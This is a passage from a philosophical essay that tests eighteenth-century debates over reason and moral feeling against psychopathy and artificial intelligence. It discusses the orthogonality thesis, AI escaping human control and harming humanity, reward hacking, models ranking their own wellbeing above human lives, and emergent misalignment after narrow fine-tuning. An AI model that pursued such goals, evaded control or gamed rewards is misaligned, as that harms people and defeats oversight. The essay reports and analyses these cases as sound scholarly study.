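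Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, argues that rationalists have a better reply: feelings are part of how we respond to reasons. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the front of the brain. On this view, a psychopath's lack of feeling can itself be a failure to respond properly to reasons. I think this reply keeps the name of rationalism but gives up part of Clarke's view, because Clarke believed that a being could see what is fit by the faculty it uses for arithmetic. If it also needs the right feelings, Hutcheson could fairly say that this was what he had argued. Coates could answer that feelings only help us to recognise reasons that exist anyway, much as Reid thought that our eyes help us to recognise the qualities of bodies.

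### Why psychopaths can't settle the dispute

Suppose that a psychopath passes every test of moral judgement. The rationalist would like to conclude that reason discovers right and wrong without help from feeling. But he grew up among people who do care about one another. His parents and teachers told him that hitting was worse than talking in class, and they probably got angrier when he hit someone. He could have learned from them which acts people condemn, and worked out what they would say about new ones, without ever judging an act wrong himself. (Language models, which produce moral judgements after training on human writing, raise the same problem.)

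Hutcheson could therefore accept all the results and compare the psychopath with a colour-blind man who knows that grass is green. Such a man can answer most questions about colour correctly and might do well on a test that uses familiar objects. Internalists sometimes say much the same about moral words. According to Sackris, Michael Smith holds that psychopaths don't make moral judgements, at least not as other people do.

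If an internalist says that a psychopath never really judges an act wrong, and his only evidence is that the psychopath isn't moved, then no possible person could count against internalism. The internalist needs some other sign that the judgement is missing. The colour-blind man gives such a sign, because he makes mistakes about unfamiliar objects whose colour he can't infer.

Suppose instead that a psychopath fails the tests. A sentimentalist would blame his lack of feeling, and a rationalist can always say that his reason is impaired. But he may also be impulsive, badly educated, bored or lying. Pathological lying is an item on the checklist, so researchers select these subjects partly for dishonesty and can't assume that their answers are honest.

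A better test would need people, and methods, with these features:

- The participants would have little or no concern for others but would be patient, prudent and good at planning. We would compare them with people who reasoned equally well and did care.
- Researchers would select them by their responses to other people's distress, and not by their crimes or by what they said about morality.
- The test would include unfamiliar moral questions, on which participants couldn't simply repeat what they had heard. It would ask separately what other people would say, what the participant himself thinks, and why.
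- Participants would gain nothing by seeming good, so researchers would keep their answers anonymous and use people who weren't trying to get out of a hospital or prison.
- Researchers would measure motive separately from judgement, with real choices made in secret. Some choices would cost the participant something, and some would cost nothing.

The choices that require no sacrifice matter because an ordinary selfish person, like Hume's miser, would probably spare a stranger pain if he could do so without giving anything up. A participant who judged that he ought to spare the stranger, gave good reasons in an unfamiliar case, and still didn't bother would be strong evidence against internalism. The evidence would be stronger if he could also argue that most people were mistaken about some moral question, because he would then be doing more than predicting their reactions.

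No experiment could remove the influence of his upbringing, because nobody could decently raise a child among people with no moral concern. If prudent people without kind feelings consistently found no reason to help strangers, the sentimentalist would have better evidence about how humans make moral judgements. But Reid could still say that these people lacked a conscience and were missing a truth.

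## Whether a capable artificial agent would reach moral conclusions

It would be wrong to raise a child among people with no moral concern to see whether reason alone would make it moral, but engineers might build a reasoner that never had a childhood. In 1740 Hume asked Hutcheson what experience we have of superior beings. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask what an artificial one would want, and they disagree much as the eighteenth-century writers did. Some expect a machine much cleverer than we are to work out what is right and do it. Others think a machine could have any level of intelligence and still care only about paperclips. The answer matters because such a machine might exceed us in strength as much as we exceed Hume's defenceless creatures, and it would then have little selfish reason to treat us well.

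### The orthogonality thesis

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the paperclip view its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals (what Hutcheson called ultimate ends) on the other. His orthogonality thesis is that possible agents can lie almost anywhere on this graph, so "more or less any level of intelligence" can be combined, at least "in principle", with "more or less any final goal". An artificial agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to fill the universe with paperclips.

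"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very stupid system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might soon do so.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The selfish reasoner has all of this, but Clarke and Price thought that reason included more. Bostrom knows his notion is narrower. He takes no side on whether Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, is irrational, and says only that the man needn't be unintelligent. So a rationalist can accept Bostrom's thesis and still hold that an intelligent agent with a bad goal is missing something it would learn through reason in the broader sense.

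Bostrom says Hume's view that beliefs can't move us without a desire would support the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Suppose Hume was wrong, and some beliefs do move people by themselves. Bostrom thinks an agent could still be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, for any of these reasons:

- It might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh whatever those beliefs moved it to do.
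- It might never acquire those beliefs, however intelligent it became.
- Its mind might be so strange that it contained nothing like our beliefs and desires.

He says much the same about moral truths. Even if they exist, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed to understand them.

On this last point, Bostrom is closer to Reid than to Hume, with whom he is often compared. Reid described a man who could reason about his interests but was blind to duty. Bostrom is closer still to Kant's note about a very rational being that never suspects there is a moral law. Hume thought there was no moral truth for reason to miss, whereas Bostrom leaves that open. But Reid wanted to know whether a man blind to duty would have obligations, while Bostrom wants to know what a powerful system would do, whether or not we could blame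 it.

### Armstrong's defence

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues against the instinctive belief that a smart enough machine would figure out the right morality. He compares the orthogonality thesis with Hume's separation of reason and morality, but says the thesis is narrower because "intelligence" and "final goals" are thinner notions than reason and morality. Calling people reasonable usually expresses approval of them. Armstrong would be happy to replace "intelligent" with "efficient", which carries less approval.

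He thinks much of the opposing view's appeal comes from its vocabulary. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would do the same task. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Hutcheson was similarly suspicious of the word "reasonable". But changing the words can also change the claim, since Price never said that efficiency leads to benevolence.

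Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Anyone can give AIXI any utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes, and in theory no other agent would do significantly better at getting a high score. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds another step:

1. Choose any goal, and imagine an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources, that has this goal.
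2. Ask it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal as well as possible.
3. If it could succeed, then a highly intelligent machine with that goal is possible.
4. So anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goals it would fail, however long it tried.

This is a strong argument about efficiency, but AIXI has no way to revise its utility function. A follower of Price would say that Armstrong has assumed what he needed to prove, much as we did when we stipulated that the selfish reasoner would never want anything new. Armstrong can reply by asking what AIXI is unable to do, since it would write moral philosophy very well if its score depended on it. The rationalist then has to say either that AIXI would still lack an understanding that no performance could reveal, or that having this understanding would change what AIXI tried to do.

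Armstrong also argues against convergence, the view that all superintelligent machines built by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Designers with immoral goals would try hard to stop their machine from becoming moral, and if convergence is true, they would have to fail even if they foresaw the change.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the thesis. They set out the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity as follows:

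1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans can also reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so they expect that a machine with more general intelligence than ours could too.

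Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go-playing program. People who fear such a program suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. If it can think that far beyond the game, they ask, why couldn't it also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go?

Their eighteenth-century counterpart is Price, who thought a being with only reason would come to value other people's happiness. They claim less than he did, because they say only that a general intelligence could revise its goals, not that it would have to become benevolent. They also cite Kant for the view that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. That view fits the *Groundwork* better than his later note.

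Häggström's reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), separates being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing this. A program that cares only about Go could likewise consider the claim that killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means "likely to lose games of Go", the program would rightly reject the claim. If it means "likely to increase suffering", the program might agree but carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

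This is very close to Hutcheson's question of *for whom* it is best that all should be happy, and the rationalist gives the same answer, that "bad" means neither of these things. Häggström accepts that this could be right. He says that a superintelligence would be bound to act morally if three things were true: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this combination a "Tall Order". Clarke believed the first two but did not fully accept the third, because he allowed that passion or self-interest could stop someone from acting on what he knew.

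Häggström explains why a paperclip-making machine would probably keep its goal even if it reflected on it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals. Its standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should usually keep its current goal. It might change if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it adopted conservation as its goal, and offered it a huge number of paperclips in return. It would then be like the selfish reasoner who makes itself benevolent because benevolent people are happier.

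But the argument assumes that a machine can judge a new goal only by the goals it already has, which Price denied. Häggström admits that his reasoning is a little circular. He is sceptical about the Tall Order, but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not be good for us. Häggström points out that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

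### Moral understanding without moral motivation

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's responsiveness to moral considerations without damaging the rest of its intelligence. He claims only that there may be a deep connection, not that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Hume's account of how we come to feel sympathy for others contains a similar idea, because he thought that sympathy and our beliefs about causes work in much the same way. Railton, however, is describing how we learn to respond to good reasons.

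Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might answer questions about what it ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about morality. If all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to start wanting what it judges to be right. This is close to the cautious rationalist's position, but Dung doesn't need to claim that there are moral truths.

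Dung's reply works against the claim that moral *skill* comes with intelligence. It is less effective against Railton's suggestion if the responsiveness Railton has in mind includes being moved to act. Dung says that a consideration can move a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the machine already has. This is Hutcheson's premise about exciting reasons, and a rationalist will want an argument for it.

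Dung also considers whether motivational internalism would make a superintelligence moral. If moral truths exist and we can know them, a superintelligence would presumably know them, and if internalism is true it would be moved by what it knew. These views aren't eccentric. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. (He adds that people who hold the first view are probably less likely than others to hold the second.)

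Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict what a machine will do. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is "not comforting." Hume would likewise have said that a selfish reasoner who repeated our moral words was not sincerely making a moral judgement.

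Someone who believes that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them has a better argument. A machine that wanted to turn us into paperclips would have to understand our morals to predict how we would resist. If that meant understanding moral truths, the machine would be moved to spare us. This would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, where great intelligence is combined with goals that harm people, but it would not rule out a highly intelligent machine that only wanted to count grains of sand. However, the machine could understand our morals without understanding moral truths, just as an atheist can predict when churches will be full by knowing what Christians believe, without believing it himself.

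### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. A guard dog could be trained to welcome burglars, but we don't expect to meet many that do. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose. Similarly, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that building a very intelligent system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal, such as human welfare.

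Evidence about what is likely doesn't refute the thesis, though critics sometimes treat it as if it did. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of how AI models handle decisions from science fiction, suggests that its results challenge the thesis because more general intelligence seems to bring common sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic, because what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs. This is a good point about animals, and one Butler would have liked. But it connects intelligence with a creature's own needs, which the selfish reasoner also has, so it doesn't lead to concern for strangers.

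A stronger argument about likelihood starts from current AI systems. The original paperclip machine does terrible things because it follows a crude instruction literally. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so badly, since language models already understand both fairly well. That makes accidents caused by misunderstanding less likely, but a system could understand perfectly what we meant and still want something else.

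Dung thinks present methods give some support to his view. Developers use reinforcement learning on most current systems, in which a system learns to earn as much of some reward as it can. They can choose almost any reward, and the system will get good at earning it. Some game-playing systems learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of real-world problems under any reward. If only some rewards could produce that general ability, a superintelligence would have a narrower range of possible goals than Bostrom thinks.

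Developers therefore have something like the job that Hutcheson gave to God, who chose a moral sense for his creatures because he wanted them to be happy. Hutcheson could assume that these creatures would turn out as God intended, but developers can't assume the same of their systems because, as Dung points out, systems often become very good at earning a badly specified reward.

### Do more capable models want the same things?

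If reason leads every mind to the same moral truths, as Clarke thought, we might expect AI models to agree more as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found something like this. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

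Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted such utilities better. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. The researchers also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when the models came from different families.

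Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models converge in their preferences because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, this result may not be an early sign of the convergence in desires that Michael Smith once argued fully rational beings would reach. Some of the preferences they found would have surprised Clarke. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

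We shouldn't take those exchange rates too literally. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Each model ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which it traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five to the task and the small Llama 8B was the least, so greater capability didn't make preferences steadier.

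Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on their choice. The more capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models largely agreed about which types of question they would rather answer, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed less about kinds of paid work, with correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed at all. Models tended to agree with others of similar capability.

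The content of this agreement is a warning to anyone who hopes to use it as evidence for rationalism. The models liked explaining concepts, and they avoided tasks from the real estate business. Nobody thinks that pure reason reveals the badness of real estate. If models can agree about that for some other reason, they could agree about cruelty for some other reason too. (All 20 also tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement.)

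Models may agree with each other without agreeing with us, and studies of how closely they match human moral views conflict. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were about 21 per cent closer to human moral preferences. At that rate, halving the distance would take nearly 900 times as many parameters. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a small sample, that more advanced models from the major companies were further from a human baseline. Neither result is much of a test of rationalism, because a rationalist could welcome both, arguing that a better reasoner might move away from us because we are wrong.

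What models say about morality may not explain what they choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral thinking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) warns that the preferences researchers measure in models need not guide their behaviour.

### When narrow training changes a model's values

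In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a little further training on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, can make a normally well-behaved model give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Others have since reproduced the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect in several other domains and linked it to patterns inside the model that represent bad personas. A little further training on harmless examples could reverse it, even when the examples were unrelated to good behaviour.

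These patterns seem to exist before the bad training begins. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied one model with 14 billion parameters. Blocking a particular set of internal patterns during the bad training reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made no difference. Adding the patterns to a model that had received no bad training made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. But blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may partly explain why it did not become broadly misaligned.

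In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such patterns in a million web documents of the kind developers use for training. The documents most closely connected with these patterns included many stories about villains and domination. Training a model directly on these documents did not reliably make it misbehave, but training it on questions and answers derived from them did.

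Hutcheson would probably say that the bad training had changed the model's constitution. Nobody gave the model an argument for harming people, and nobody had to refute one to change it back. This is a problem for the view that the model's earlier good behaviour was a conclusion it had reached by reasoning. Clarke could reply that bad company and bad habits corrupt people too, and that this doesn't show they never knew what was right. To test that reply, we would need to know whether the retrained models still judged correctly while behaving badly.

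*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports on versions of one model trained on six kinds of bad material, including poor medical advice. Some of the versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified themselves as aligned. Neither kind closely fits Clarke's picture of a wrongdoer who condemns himself. A model that calls itself misaligned may only be playing a villain consistently, and one that calls itself aligned doesn't condemn itself at all.

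### Why a language model isn't a selfish reasoner

A language model learns by predicting an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reward it for answers that people approve of. Unlike the selfish reasoner, it doesn't begin with perfect reasoning or a single ultimate desire. We don't know whether it has any happiness to pursue. Even GPT-4o, whose choices showed a preference for its own wellbeing, gave weight to other people's lives in the same set of choices.

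The text used to train a model matters most here, because nearly everything people write about one another contains some praise or blame. That text includes thousands of descriptions of illness by people who wanted the illness to end, and may well include works by Hutcheson, Clarke and Price. If the model ranks sparing a thousand strangers above eating a dinner, it may have learned this from people with a moral sense. The psychopath who grew up among caring people raised the same difficulty, but he at least had some experiences that didn't come from other people's writing.

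A model could learn either moral or immoral behaviour from human writing, so neither its agreement with human morality nor its bad behaviour shows whether reason alone can discover morality.

*Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to Clarke's position, though with less confidence, when it suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. Researchers could base a better test on the comparison with mathematics, since a system can learn the rules of arithmetic and then prove something nobody taught it. They could try to train a general reasoner on logic, science and plain records of what illness does to people, with all praise and blame removed, and they would have to avoid rewarding it for kindness. If it then concluded, without prompting, that a stranger's pain was worth preventing, that would be much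 better evidence for Price's view than any current model can provide. If it also gave something up to prevent the pain, that would be evidence about motive as well.

Removing the praise and blame would be very hard, because ordinary words such as "victim", "nurse" and "neglect" express some of it. If the system never mentioned the strangers, Reid could say that its makers had left out a conscience.
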